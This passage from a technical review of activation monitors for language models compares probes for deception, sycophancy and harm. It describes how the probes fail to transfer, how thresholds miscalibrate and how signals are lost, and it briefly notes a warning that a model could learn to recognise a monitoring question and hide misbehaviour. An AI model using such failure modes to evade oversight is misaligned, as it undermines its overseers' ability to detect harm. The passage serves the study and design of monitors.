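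A short calculation shows why the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer. Let *δ* be the difference between the mean activations of the two classes in the test data. If *w*_B is the best linear probe for these data by Fisher's criterion, it is proportional to Σ⁻¹*δ*, so Σ*w*_B is proportional to *δ*. The cosine's numerator is then proportional to *w*_A · *δ*, the gap between the classes' mean scores under probe A. If each probe's gap is measured in standard deviations of its own scores, probe A's gap equals probe B's times the Mahalanobis cosine.

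If the scores within each class are normally distributed, the classes are equally large, and probe B has an AUROC of 0.99, then Mahalanobis cosines of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give probe A an AUROC of 0.62, 0.75 and 0.88, so the relationship is almost linear. Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work, but they found the same pattern in simulations with five artificial distributions, some with heavy tails. In these simulations, *R*² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

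The close fit is thus largely a mathematical property of linear probes, and is weak evidence about how models represent truth. The measure also can't predict transfer to a new, unlabeled task, because finding *w*_B requires labels from that task. But it could show whether Kim and Lee's nearly orthogonal readouts also give different scores.

### Separating general from specific directions

A probe trained on one dataset doesn't show which part of its direction is general. Ying and colleagues separated the parts with a procedure they call Stratified INLP, after an older method, iterative nullspace projection. It has two stages:

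1. Train a probe on all domains, remove its direction from every activation, then train a new probe on what remains. Repeat this several times to get a set of general directions at right angles to one another.
2. With the general directions removed, do the same for each domain separately, using only its own data.

Between these stages, they also removed directions that worked for some groups of domains but not all. The main text reports five directions for all domains, three for the four factual and logical kinds of truth, six for definitional, empirical and fictional statements, and four for each individual domain. The appendix gives slightly different counts.

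The first general direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain. The domain-specific directions were accurate on their own domains, but most were close to chance on the others. With ten domains, the counts in the main text add up to 54 directions, less than 1% of the 8,192 available. A basis containing all 54 would be small enough for a monitor, but finding them required labels from every domain.

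A second experiment showed that many directions are shared by some domains but not all. It used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label while changing the activations as little as possible. After Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth, probes trained on the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, and still transferred to some domains but failed on others. A model fitted to these results assigned most of the capacity to directions that three to six domains share. If this is right, dividing a monitor's basis into one universal part and one part for each task would miss much of the structure.

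Directions that help with detection may not help change the model's behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding most of the domain-specific directions made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while adding a general one had the opposite effect.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, can also weaken transfer. Probes trained on factual and logical truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Two Qwen models showed a similar decline, but only when the probes were trained with a stronger penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between sycophantic lies and the other kinds may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't establish that cause,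 but it is a reason to retest a shared basis after post-training.

### Negation, counting and arithmetic

Statements can also differ in how much work they take to check. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compares nine tasks of varying difficulty, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column of the table gives the share of the variance at layer 25 along the direction of each task's own probe.

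| Task | Example | Variance along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France | 3.3% |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany | 1.1% |
| Counting, six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece | 1.1% |
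| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

Even for simple facts, whether a probe transfers depends on the layer. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements as truer than true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement. Testing an early-layer probe only on plain statements would not reveal the reversal.

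At layer 25, probes transferred well among the three simple factual tasks. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic also transferred to them, with an average AUROC of 0.96, even though arithmetic has no obvious connection to facts about cities. But transfer to harder tasks was poor. A probe trained on counting two cities scored only 0.57 on counting five, while a probe trained on the five-city task scored 0.82, so the activations contained some information that the two-city probe did not detect.

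The drop begins with a list of three cities. With two, the model can check whether both cities are in the country without counting, so that task is closer to the simple factual ones. Probes showed a similar decline on arithmetic. Those trained on problems with one operation did worse on problems with two and worse still on problems with three, and a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

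Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the model could solve these problems itself. An 8-billion-parameter model may not work out whether a three-step equation is correct while reading it, and then a probe would have nothing to detect. The harder statements are also longer, which could affect the results.

The variances in the table are another reason to be cautious about choosing a basis by variance. On simple facts, truth accounts for a large share of the variance, so a few principal components would probably retain much of it. On one-step arithmetic, the probe separates correct from incorrect equations well, but its direction has only 1% of the variance. That is still about 40 times the average for 4,096 directions, so a basis of 50 components might or might not retain it.

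Instructions also affect transfer. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and also tried similar wordings. With these instructions, the one-step arithmetic probe scored 1.0 on the three simple factual tasks, and the two-step probe, which had transferred weakly without them, averaged 0.96. Counting and harder arithmetic remained difficult. In two Gemma models, mainly the probes trained on counting improved.

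Neither the added question nor "Answer:" was enough alone. Without "Answer:", the probe directions stayed close to those for plain statements, and replacing the question with a meaningless sentence didn't improve transfer as much. The full prompt probably makes the model compute its answer at the token where the probe reads its activation. Ordinary conversations contain no such question. A monitor could add one, but the model would have to process the text again, which would increase the compute needed to use the probe.

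### Three persona coordinates

Mahadik and Skapars (2026) appear to have run the closest published test of a monitor that uses a small shared basis, in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*. They built a basis from the activations of a model playing different characters, then trained probes on other datasets using only three of its coordinates.

For deception, the characters were eight deceivers, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, seven honest figures, such as a whistleblower and an archivist, and the default assistant. Llama 3.2-3B played each character under two versions of the instructions and answered ten questions about disclosure, such as whether to mention earlier warnings when handing over a project. Mahadik and Skapars averaged the layer 14 activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character. They subtracted the average of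 these vectors from each one and kept the first three principal components.

They built a second basis for sycophancy from five flattering and five critical characters. For each behaviour, they trained a separate probe on each of five datasets and tested it on all five. Each probe was a logistic regression on the three coordinates.

The first component cleanly separated harmful from harmless characters, and it gave useful scores on the unfamiliar datasets without further training. Probes trained on the three coordinates transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on full activations, and the gains were largest where the full-activation probes had been weak. But some probes did worse on the dataset they were trained on, and the projection may have removed useful information along with misleading details. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Probes transferred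 well within each cluster but poorly between them, and using the persona coordinates improved transfer between the clusters.

A combined basis, made from 13 harmful and 12 harmless characters, also helped many probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. This is the most relevant result for a shared monitor because the same basis helped with two kinds of behaviour.

Part of the improvement may come simply from the probes having fewer weights. A full activation in this model has 3,072 entries, while the training sets contained only 84 to 599 examples, so the full probes could easily fit accidental features of one dataset. Mahadik and Skapars therefore compared the persona basis with a random subspace, to measure the effect of reducing the dimension alone, and with principal components of the dataset's own activations, to test whether high-variance directions would work as well.

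These controls matter more than the comparison with full activations, but the written conclusions include a claim of improvement only over full activations. The appendix also describes the random subspace as one-dimensional, which makes it a weak control for a three-dimensional basis. A random three-dimensional subspace and a full probe with a carefully tuned penalty would be fairer comparisons. Some of the test sets were also very small. The smallest had 22 examples, so an AUROC of 0.75 on it has a standard error of about 0.1.

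The persona basis also differs from what common principal components or pooled covariance would give, because its directions describe differences between characters' mean activations. Pooling the covariance within each character would subtract those means and discard the differences. Although the principal component analysis used no labels, the researchers chose characters from opposite ends of the behaviour they wanted to detect. The basis is therefore closer to a readout, like Nadaf's persona subspace, and its success doesn't show that a basis fitted to ordinary activity would transfer equally well.

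### Shared templates and varied styles

Perfect transfer can be misleading when all the datasets come from the same template. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained separate probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B to recognise lies about geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each domain. Each probe scored 1.0 on the other two domains. But every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, a probe that only recognised the game would also score 1.0.

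A further experiment changed the template by training probes on lies from the fiction game and testing them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. Within a model family, the average AUROC was 0.873. This experiment also represented activations by their similarity to 48 reference prompts, so the change of template may not be the only reason for the drop from 1.0. The result is better evidence of transfer than the perfect scores, but the model was still instructed to mislead someone in both games.

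*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) shows more directly that a probe may detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie. In one dataset, system prompts told Google's Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. When told to answer falsely, the models still answered correctly in an estimated 29% to 41% of cases. Probes detected these cases as reliably as the real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. Such a probe could help an operator who wants an alarm whenever a model is instructed to deceive, but it might not catch a lie that nobody requested.

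Kumar also tested transfer between this dataset, a set of role-play deceptions, and a set in which the model's answer contradicts its estimated belief. The table gives the AUROC for two model sizes.

| Trained on | Model | False answers | Role-play | Contradicted belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 4B | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| False answers | 27B | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 4B | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
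| Role-play | 27B | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted belief | 4B | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.00 |
| Contradicted belief | 27B | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Transfer can work in one direction between two datasets and fail in the other. In the 4B model, the role-play probe worked fairly well on both other datasets, but neither of their probes worked on role-play. The lowest scores were well below chance, which means those probes separated the classes but treated the wrong one as deceptive. For example, an AUROC of 0.147 becomes 0.853 if we reverse the sign of the score. A probe like this is worse for a monitor than one at chance, because it would raise more alarms on honest answers than on lies.

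The transfer tests don't establish Kumar's conclusion that no universal probe is possible, because each probe was trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues found a good joint probe despite similar transfer failures. Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, because the first principal component gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80 on the false-answer dataset. But a linear probe on the full activation also uses a single direction, and its AUROC was at least 0.998.

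On the same test, probes that used activations projected onto the first five principal components of the training activations had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99, and those that used 50 components had AUROCs of at least 0.994. The leading components therefore contained nearly all the information needed for this dataset. That may be because the opposing system prompts change the activations a lot, whereas naturally occurring deception might not.

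Probes work better on new response styles when their training data includes a variety of styles. When Kumar told the models to answer like a pirate, a robot or a poet, among other styles, probes trained on plain answers became much less accurate. Kumar then added four styles to the training data and tested the probes on four others. The average AUROC on the new styles rose from 0.916 to 0.979 in the 4B model and from 0.921 to 0.983 in the 27B model. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, but its AUROC in the 27B model rose from 0.793 to 0.932.

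Kumar also describes the result for the 27B model as a recovery from 0.485, the average over all eight styles in an earlier test. That test used layer 27, while the later one used layer 34, where the plain probe already scored 0.921 on the new styles. Varied training therefore added about 0.06 at layer 34, so most of the apparent recovery has another cause.

### One probe trained on everything

Pairwise transfer tests whether one dataset is enough to find a direction that works on another. If the test fails, a direction that works on both may still exist. Joint training is a way to find such a direction, and its success on new examples shows that one set of weights can work on every domain in the training data.

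Successful joint training doesn't show that the domains represent lying in the same way. In the earlier example, tasks A and B had separate readout axes, and a probe with equal weights on both scored 0.88 on each task, because the other task's axis added noise. If activations on each task hardly vary along the other task's axis, with a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the probe with equal weights scores 0.998 on both tasks, but a probe trained on one task still scores 0.5 on the other. Joint training then succeeds although the tasks share no readout. Ying and colleagues consider it possible that their general directions combine separate readouts in this way.

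A joint probe can also rank examples well within every dataset but need a different threshold for each. The same problem affects transfer to new data. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read Qwen models' activations and were trained on a different dataset. When set to catch 90% of lies, these detectors flagged more than 30% of truthful answers.

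A joint probe may use one shared direction or add up several task-specific ones. The difference matters little for the tasks it was trained on but a great deal for a new task, because the sum of the old directions may include nothing that detects the new one. Researchers can test for this by leaving whole domains out of the joint training, but Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples from its training domains. They cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly to other tasks.

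## When do separate monitors beat a shared one?

Separate monitors do better than a shared one when the tasks' signals lie in different directions and there are enough labels to learn each task's direction. When labels are scarce, a shared monitor can do better, but only if the tasks share a readout.

A calculation shows how large both effects can be. Suppose 50 tasks have activations with 4,096 dimensions, whitened so that the noise is equal in every direction, and the best possible probe on each task has an AUROC of 0.92. We fit a separate probe for each task by taking the difference between its mean harmful and mean harmless activations. For the shared probe, we average these differences over all 50 tasks.

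| Labels of each kind, per task | Separate probe | Shared probe, same readout on every task | Shared probe, readouts at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

A separate probe trained on 100 labels of each kind is mostly noise, so averaging over tasks helps a great deal if the tasks share a readout. If they don't, the shared probe stays close to chance however many labels we collect. Separate probes would do better if the signal lay in a few dominant directions, because a penalty on large weights would favor those directions.

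One compromise is to share a basis across tasks but fit separate weights for each. If we already knew 50 directions that contained every task's readout, a probe fitted within them on 100 labels of each kind would reach 0.89, even if the readouts were at right angles to each other. But a shared basis may leave out the signal or fit some tasks much better than others, and even a good one can give scores that aren't comparable between tasks.

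### Signals in low-variance directions

Principal components keep the directions in which activations vary most, so they lose any signal that lies elsewhere. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) found signs that this is common (*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*). They studied 17 models and 27 concepts, each concept defined by pairs of words, such as a country and its capital. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the final-layer activations of the paired words, then measured how much of the resulting vector lay in high-variance directions.

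Recovering half of a concept vector's squared length required directions that account for 93% of the total variance, on average, compared with only 76% for a random vector. But in two small Llama models, concept vectors were about the same as random ones in this respect, and in OLMoE they lay in higher-variance directions than random ones did.

A more serious limitation is that these variances come from the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The directions in which this matrix varies most may differ from those in which activations vary most. The study therefore doesn't directly show what would be lost by keeping only the top principal components of activations.

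Acharya and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from either the top or the bottom tenth of the directions. The top tenth did better in six of eight models, with an accuracy of 62.8% against 57.6% in Llama-3.2-3B. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the bottom tenth did better, with 57.6% against 55.7% in the 3-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3-4B, the top tenth did better on English text but worse on Chinese. Classifiers that used every direction reached 78% to 86%, and the gaps between the top and bottom tenths are small by comparison, so information about syntax is present across the whole spectrum.

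The contrast between meaning and syntax is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. Sixteen of the 27 concepts concern grammatical forms such as verb endings, and they lay about as deep in the spectrum as the others. The reversal in Qwen 2.5 doesn't make principal components safer in that model either, because its concept vectors were among the deepest of all.

One remedy is to choose directions by how well they separate the labels. Principal component analysis ranks directions by their variance *λ*. Fisher's discriminant criterion ranks them by *δ*²/*λ*, where *δ* is the gap between the harmful and harmless means along a direction. In the earlier example, where three pooled components limited the AUROC on task A to 0.64, Fisher's criterion gives axis 2 a score of 1²/4 = 0.25 and the discarded axis 4 a score of 0.6²/0.1 = 3.6. The single best discriminant direction keeps the full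 AUROC of 0.92.

To get a discriminant basis for many tasks, we compute each task's vector of gaps *δ*ₜ and average their products:

*M* = Σ *w*ₜ*δ*ₜ*δ*ₜᵀ

The basis consists of the leading eigenvectors of *W*⁻¹*M*, where *W* is the pooled covariance around each task's harmful and harmless means. Multiplying *δ*ₜ by its own transpose prevents two tasks with opposite gaps from cancelling. With *T* tasks, the method gives at most *T* directions. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, we have to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to *W* before inverting it.

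A discriminant basis needs labels for every task used to build it, and with few labels its directions are as noisy as the separate probes in the table above. It also covers only labelled kinds of harm, so catching new kinds would still need a residual statistic.

### Large and small tasks

If we weight each task by its amount of data, a small task has little effect on the shared basis. Suppose one task supplies 95% of the activations and another supplies 5%. A direction in which only the small task varies, with a variance of 10, adds 0.5 to the pooled covariance, about as much as a direction in which only the large task varies, with a variance of 0.53. With equal weights, the small task's direction would add 5. We can also divide each task's covariance by its total variance, so that a task doesn't dominate just because its activations are more spread out.

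Equal weighting gives a task with 50 activations as much influence as one with 50,000, so the smaller task's sampling errors carry over into the basis. Capping the weights of large tasks is a reasonable compromise. Equal weighting also doesn't guarantee a good fit for every task. In the earlier three-task example, the tasks had equal weight, but three pooled components kept only 79% of task C's variance.

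A minimum retained variance deals with this directly. We set a floor, such as 95% of each task's variance on held-out activations, and extend the basis until every task reaches it:

1. Start with a few pooled components and compute the share of variance they keep on each task.
2. Take the task with the lowest share, and find the direction outside the basis in which it varies most.
3. Add this direction to the basis, and repeat until every task passes.

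In the example, the procedure adds axis 4 and stops.

When the number of directions is fixed, we can choose the basis that maximises the lowest share of variance kept on any task. In the example, the best three-dimensional basis by this criterion keeps 90% of the variance on each of the three tasks, compared with 99%, 99% and 79% for the pooled basis. It drops a direction tilted between axes 2, 3 and 4. The average falls from 93% to 90%, and the basis no longer lines up with the common axes, so a T-squared statistic needs each task's full covariance within the subspace.

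A monitor can also give each task a few private directions in addition to the shared ones, as partial common principal components and JIVE do. This can catch attacks that would be missed if every task's directions were in one large basis. Suppose an attack on task A moves an activation 3 units along axis 4, which is 9.5 standard deviations for that task. With all four axes in the basis and pooled variances, this adds only 8.4 to the T-squared statistic, whose 1% threshold is 13.3. If axis 4 is instead private to task C, the same movement falls into task A's residual and raises an alarm. However, using private directions requires identifying which task is being monitored.

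### Calibrating alarms across tasks

Tasks that share a basis may still need different thresholds, as the earlier calculations showed. Gao tested how well thresholds carry over by setting them on harmless cases and measuring the false-alarm rate on new ones. Each case counted once, even if it involved several attempts at the same task, because an operator has to review the whole case. The table gives the results for monitors that used activations alone.

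| Test | Harmless cases for calibration | False alarms with a 5% limit | False alarms with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Predicting refusals | 372 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

The AgentDojo result is the most worrying for a shared monitor. The calibration and test cases involved different user tasks, and the false-alarm rate was almost twice the limit. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate this high would have been less than 0.2%. The overall rate also hid differences between groups of tasks. With the 5% limit, a comparison monitor that didn't use activations raised two false alarms in 75 harmless cases. Both were among the 14 cases involving the messaging program Slack, a rate of 14% for that group.

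On ST-WebAgentBench, a test of web agents, there were too few harmless cases to set any threshold. Gao's rule requires 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the limit. If a threshold had a true false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that 59 independent harmless cases all stayed below it would be slightly under 5%, so a 5% limit needs at least 59 cases. By the same calculation, a 1% limit needs at least 299. These figures are for a single task. To have 95% confidence that 50 tasks are all within a 5% limit, we need 135 cases from each, or 6,750 in total.

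Separate monitors need many more harmless cases when the task is unknown at run time. One could run all 50 and raise an alarm if any does, but their false alarms add up. To keep the total false-alarm rate below 1%, one would have to limit each monitor to 0.02%, and Gao's rule would then require about 15,000 harmless cases per monitor. A single shared score with one threshold avoids this problem, although its false-alarm rate may still vary between tasks.

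### Prompted probes and sparse autoencoders

One can ask the model a question specific to each task instead of looking for a fixed basis that suits them all. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They added a question after each passage, such as whether it contained violence, then trained a probe on the activation at the last token. They call this prompted probing. It probably works for the same reason as the added questions in Poulis and colleagues' tests of truth probes.

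They compared it with plain probes and with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

The directions *d*ⱼ are the same for all inputs, so they form a shared basis in a loose sense. But the basis is overcomplete (it has more directions than the activation has dimensions), so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. OpenAI's autoencoder had about 512,000 directions, of which only 64 had a nonzero coefficient *z*ⱼ for any one token. Different tasks can therefore use different directions instead of all sharing one small subspace.

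To classify a passage, Tillman and Mossing took each coefficient's largest value across the passage's tokens. They kept the 1,000 coefficients whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. They tested all the methods on detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions, and on judging whether film reviews were positive.

The ranking depended on the amount of training data:

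- With few labelled examples, prompted probes generally did best, and their advantage over plain probes was largest.
- With many examples, probes on autoencoder coefficients were about as good as prompted probes, and both generally beat plain probes.
- Simply asking the model for its answer needed no training examples and was a strong baseline. Given enough data, even plain probes could beat it. All the probes were much better at detecting false answers.

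Prompted probes also performed better on new kinds of data. When training used only English passages, autoencoder probes did worse on other languages than plain probes that were equally accurate on English. Prompted probes matched or beat plain probes in all four tests on new kinds of data. Combining prompts with autoencoders brought little further improvement.

The main disadvantage of prompting is the extra computation, but placing the question only after the passage reduces it, because the model can process the passage once and reuse the result for every question. With a passage of 2,000 tokens and 50 questions of 40 tokens each, the model processes 4,000 tokens. If each question also came before the passage, it would process more than 100,000. Tillman and Mossing found that questions placed only at the end worked almost as well.

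These results don't settle whether prompted probes are the best monitors. The researchers report, without giving figures, that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. They also warn that a model might learn to recognise the monitoring question and hide its own misbehaviour, which can't happen with a probe that adds nothing to the input. Autoencoders, like principal components, may neglect signals with little variance, because they are trained to reproduce activations with a small squared error.

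### One covariance or many local ones

Chen and colleagues tested whether one global covariance is enough to detect harm without harmful examples. For each model, they collected about 206,000 safe examples, including instruction-following data and the safe parts of safety benchmarks. They recorded the activation at the last token of the model's own response. The harmful test data consisted of requests for harmful content, hateful language, and prompts from eight attack methods.

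The local methods first convert activations into sparse autoencoder coefficients and cluster the safe examples. One method uses the same set of frequently active coefficients for every cluster and measures the distance to the nearest cluster's centre. Another learns a separate set of coefficients for each cluster, along with small adjustments to the autoencoder, and measures the reconstruction error. The table gives averages over the five larger models.

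| Detector | AUROC | Harm detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.893 | 48% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.903 | 61% |
| Shared coefficients, separate cluster centres | 0.904 | 47% |
| Coefficients learned for each cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
| Linear probe trained with labels | 0.986 | 94% |

The AUROCs of the unlabelled detectors were close, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the mixture and the learned local method caught considerably more harm than the single Gaussian. The method with separate centres but shared coefficients did no better than the single Gaussian, so locality alone doesn't explain the difference. Choosing the most frequently active coefficients within each cluster reduced the average AUROC to 0.790, so separate subspaces help only if the method for choosing them is good.

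The clusters also needed different thresholds. In Llama 3 8B, a global threshold with a 5% false alarm rate flagged no safe examples in 71 of 98 clusters, but flagged more than half of the safe examples in 7 others. New kinds of harmless data were a bigger problem. When Chen and colleagues added two benign datasets absent from training, the AUROC of the method with shared coefficients fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model, so in the worst cases the detector usually ranked harmless examples above harmful ones.

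They corrected this by rescaling the score *s* separately in each cluster *c*:

new score = *a*_c *s* + *b*_c

They fitted *a* and *b* for each cluster to labelled examples, and pulled the values toward common ones where a cluster had few labelled examples. Using the same *a* and *b* for all clusters would leave the ranking unchanged. With labels for 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99.

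This correction uses more labels than 1% suggests. In Llama 3 8B, one cluster contained more than 60,000 harmful examples, so 1% was at least 600 labels. The harmful and the new harmless examples were concentrated in different clusters, and the labels came from the same datasets as the test examples. The method could therefore do well largely by learning which clusters were mostly harmful, and it might not recognise a new attack in a cluster without harmful labels.

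### Comparing with the model's own refusals

Any monitor should add something to the model's own refusals. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, using 15 models and reworded harmful and harmless requests. They treated each refusal as an alarm and set every monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The table gives the median share of harmful requests caught.

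| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 32% |
| Small neural-network probe, at the end of the request | 36% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

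Latent Guard is a published detector that compares an activation with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. It does best just before the reply, when the model's activation already reflects whether it is about to refuse. To check whether the detector was only copying this decision, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. They measured how well each model's score predicted that model's own refusals on these requests, as an AUROC, and calculated

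AUROC for model A + AUROC for model B − 1

This is zero for any score that depends only on the text, because such a score can't follow both models when they disagree. Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the request but 0.23 just before the reply. Across 38 combinations of detector, training set and position, every one that clearly beat the model's refusals also followed the model's decision closely. Those that didn't follow it gained at most 3 percentage points.

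Part of the gain over refusals came from counting refusals by searching replies for standard phrases, which missed refusals worded differently. In a check of 135 replies to harmful requests that the study had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The study also didn't test probes that combine information from many tokens, such as McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe.

Probes at the end of the request clearly beat the model's refusals in one case, when the threshold depended only on harmless requests with alarming words. Probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind then caught at least 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than refusals did. But at that threshold, the linear probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the model refused 4% of them.

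In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors, including probes and text classifiers, at a 1% false-alarm rate. They caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4, and they tended to miss the same requests. With the 1% limit applied to each pair of monitors as a whole, flagging a request when either monitor flagged it never beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat it for only one of 21 pairs.

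Running more monitors is therefore no substitute for better training data. Karne found that retraining one text classifier on harmful and harmless requests with varied wording raised its detection rate on harmful requests that the model answered from 24% to 89%. Evaluators of a shared monitor should report this rate separately for each task, because a high overall detection rate may come mostly from requests that the model would have refused anyway.

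### Choosing a design

The label counts in this table are rough guides. The recommendation to use a discriminant basis rests more on theory and the calculations above than on direct tests. In every case, thresholds should come from harmless data for each task when the task is known, and from a mixture that resembles real traffic when it isn't.

| Number of tasks | Labels per task | Task known at run time? | Design the evidence favours |
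|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Thousands | Yes | A separate probe for each task |
| A few | Thousands | No | One probe trained on all tasks and tested on tasks left out of training |
| Many | Dozens to hundreds | Yes | A discriminant basis from earlier, well-labelled tasks, with separate weights for each task |
| Many | Dozens to hundreds | No | Prompted probes if extra computation is affordable, otherwise one probe trained on varied data |
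| Any | None, only normal data | Yes | A separate mean and variances for each task, with a residual statistic |
| Any | None, only normal data | No | A mixture of Gaussians or a learned local method, as an addition to a labelled monitor |
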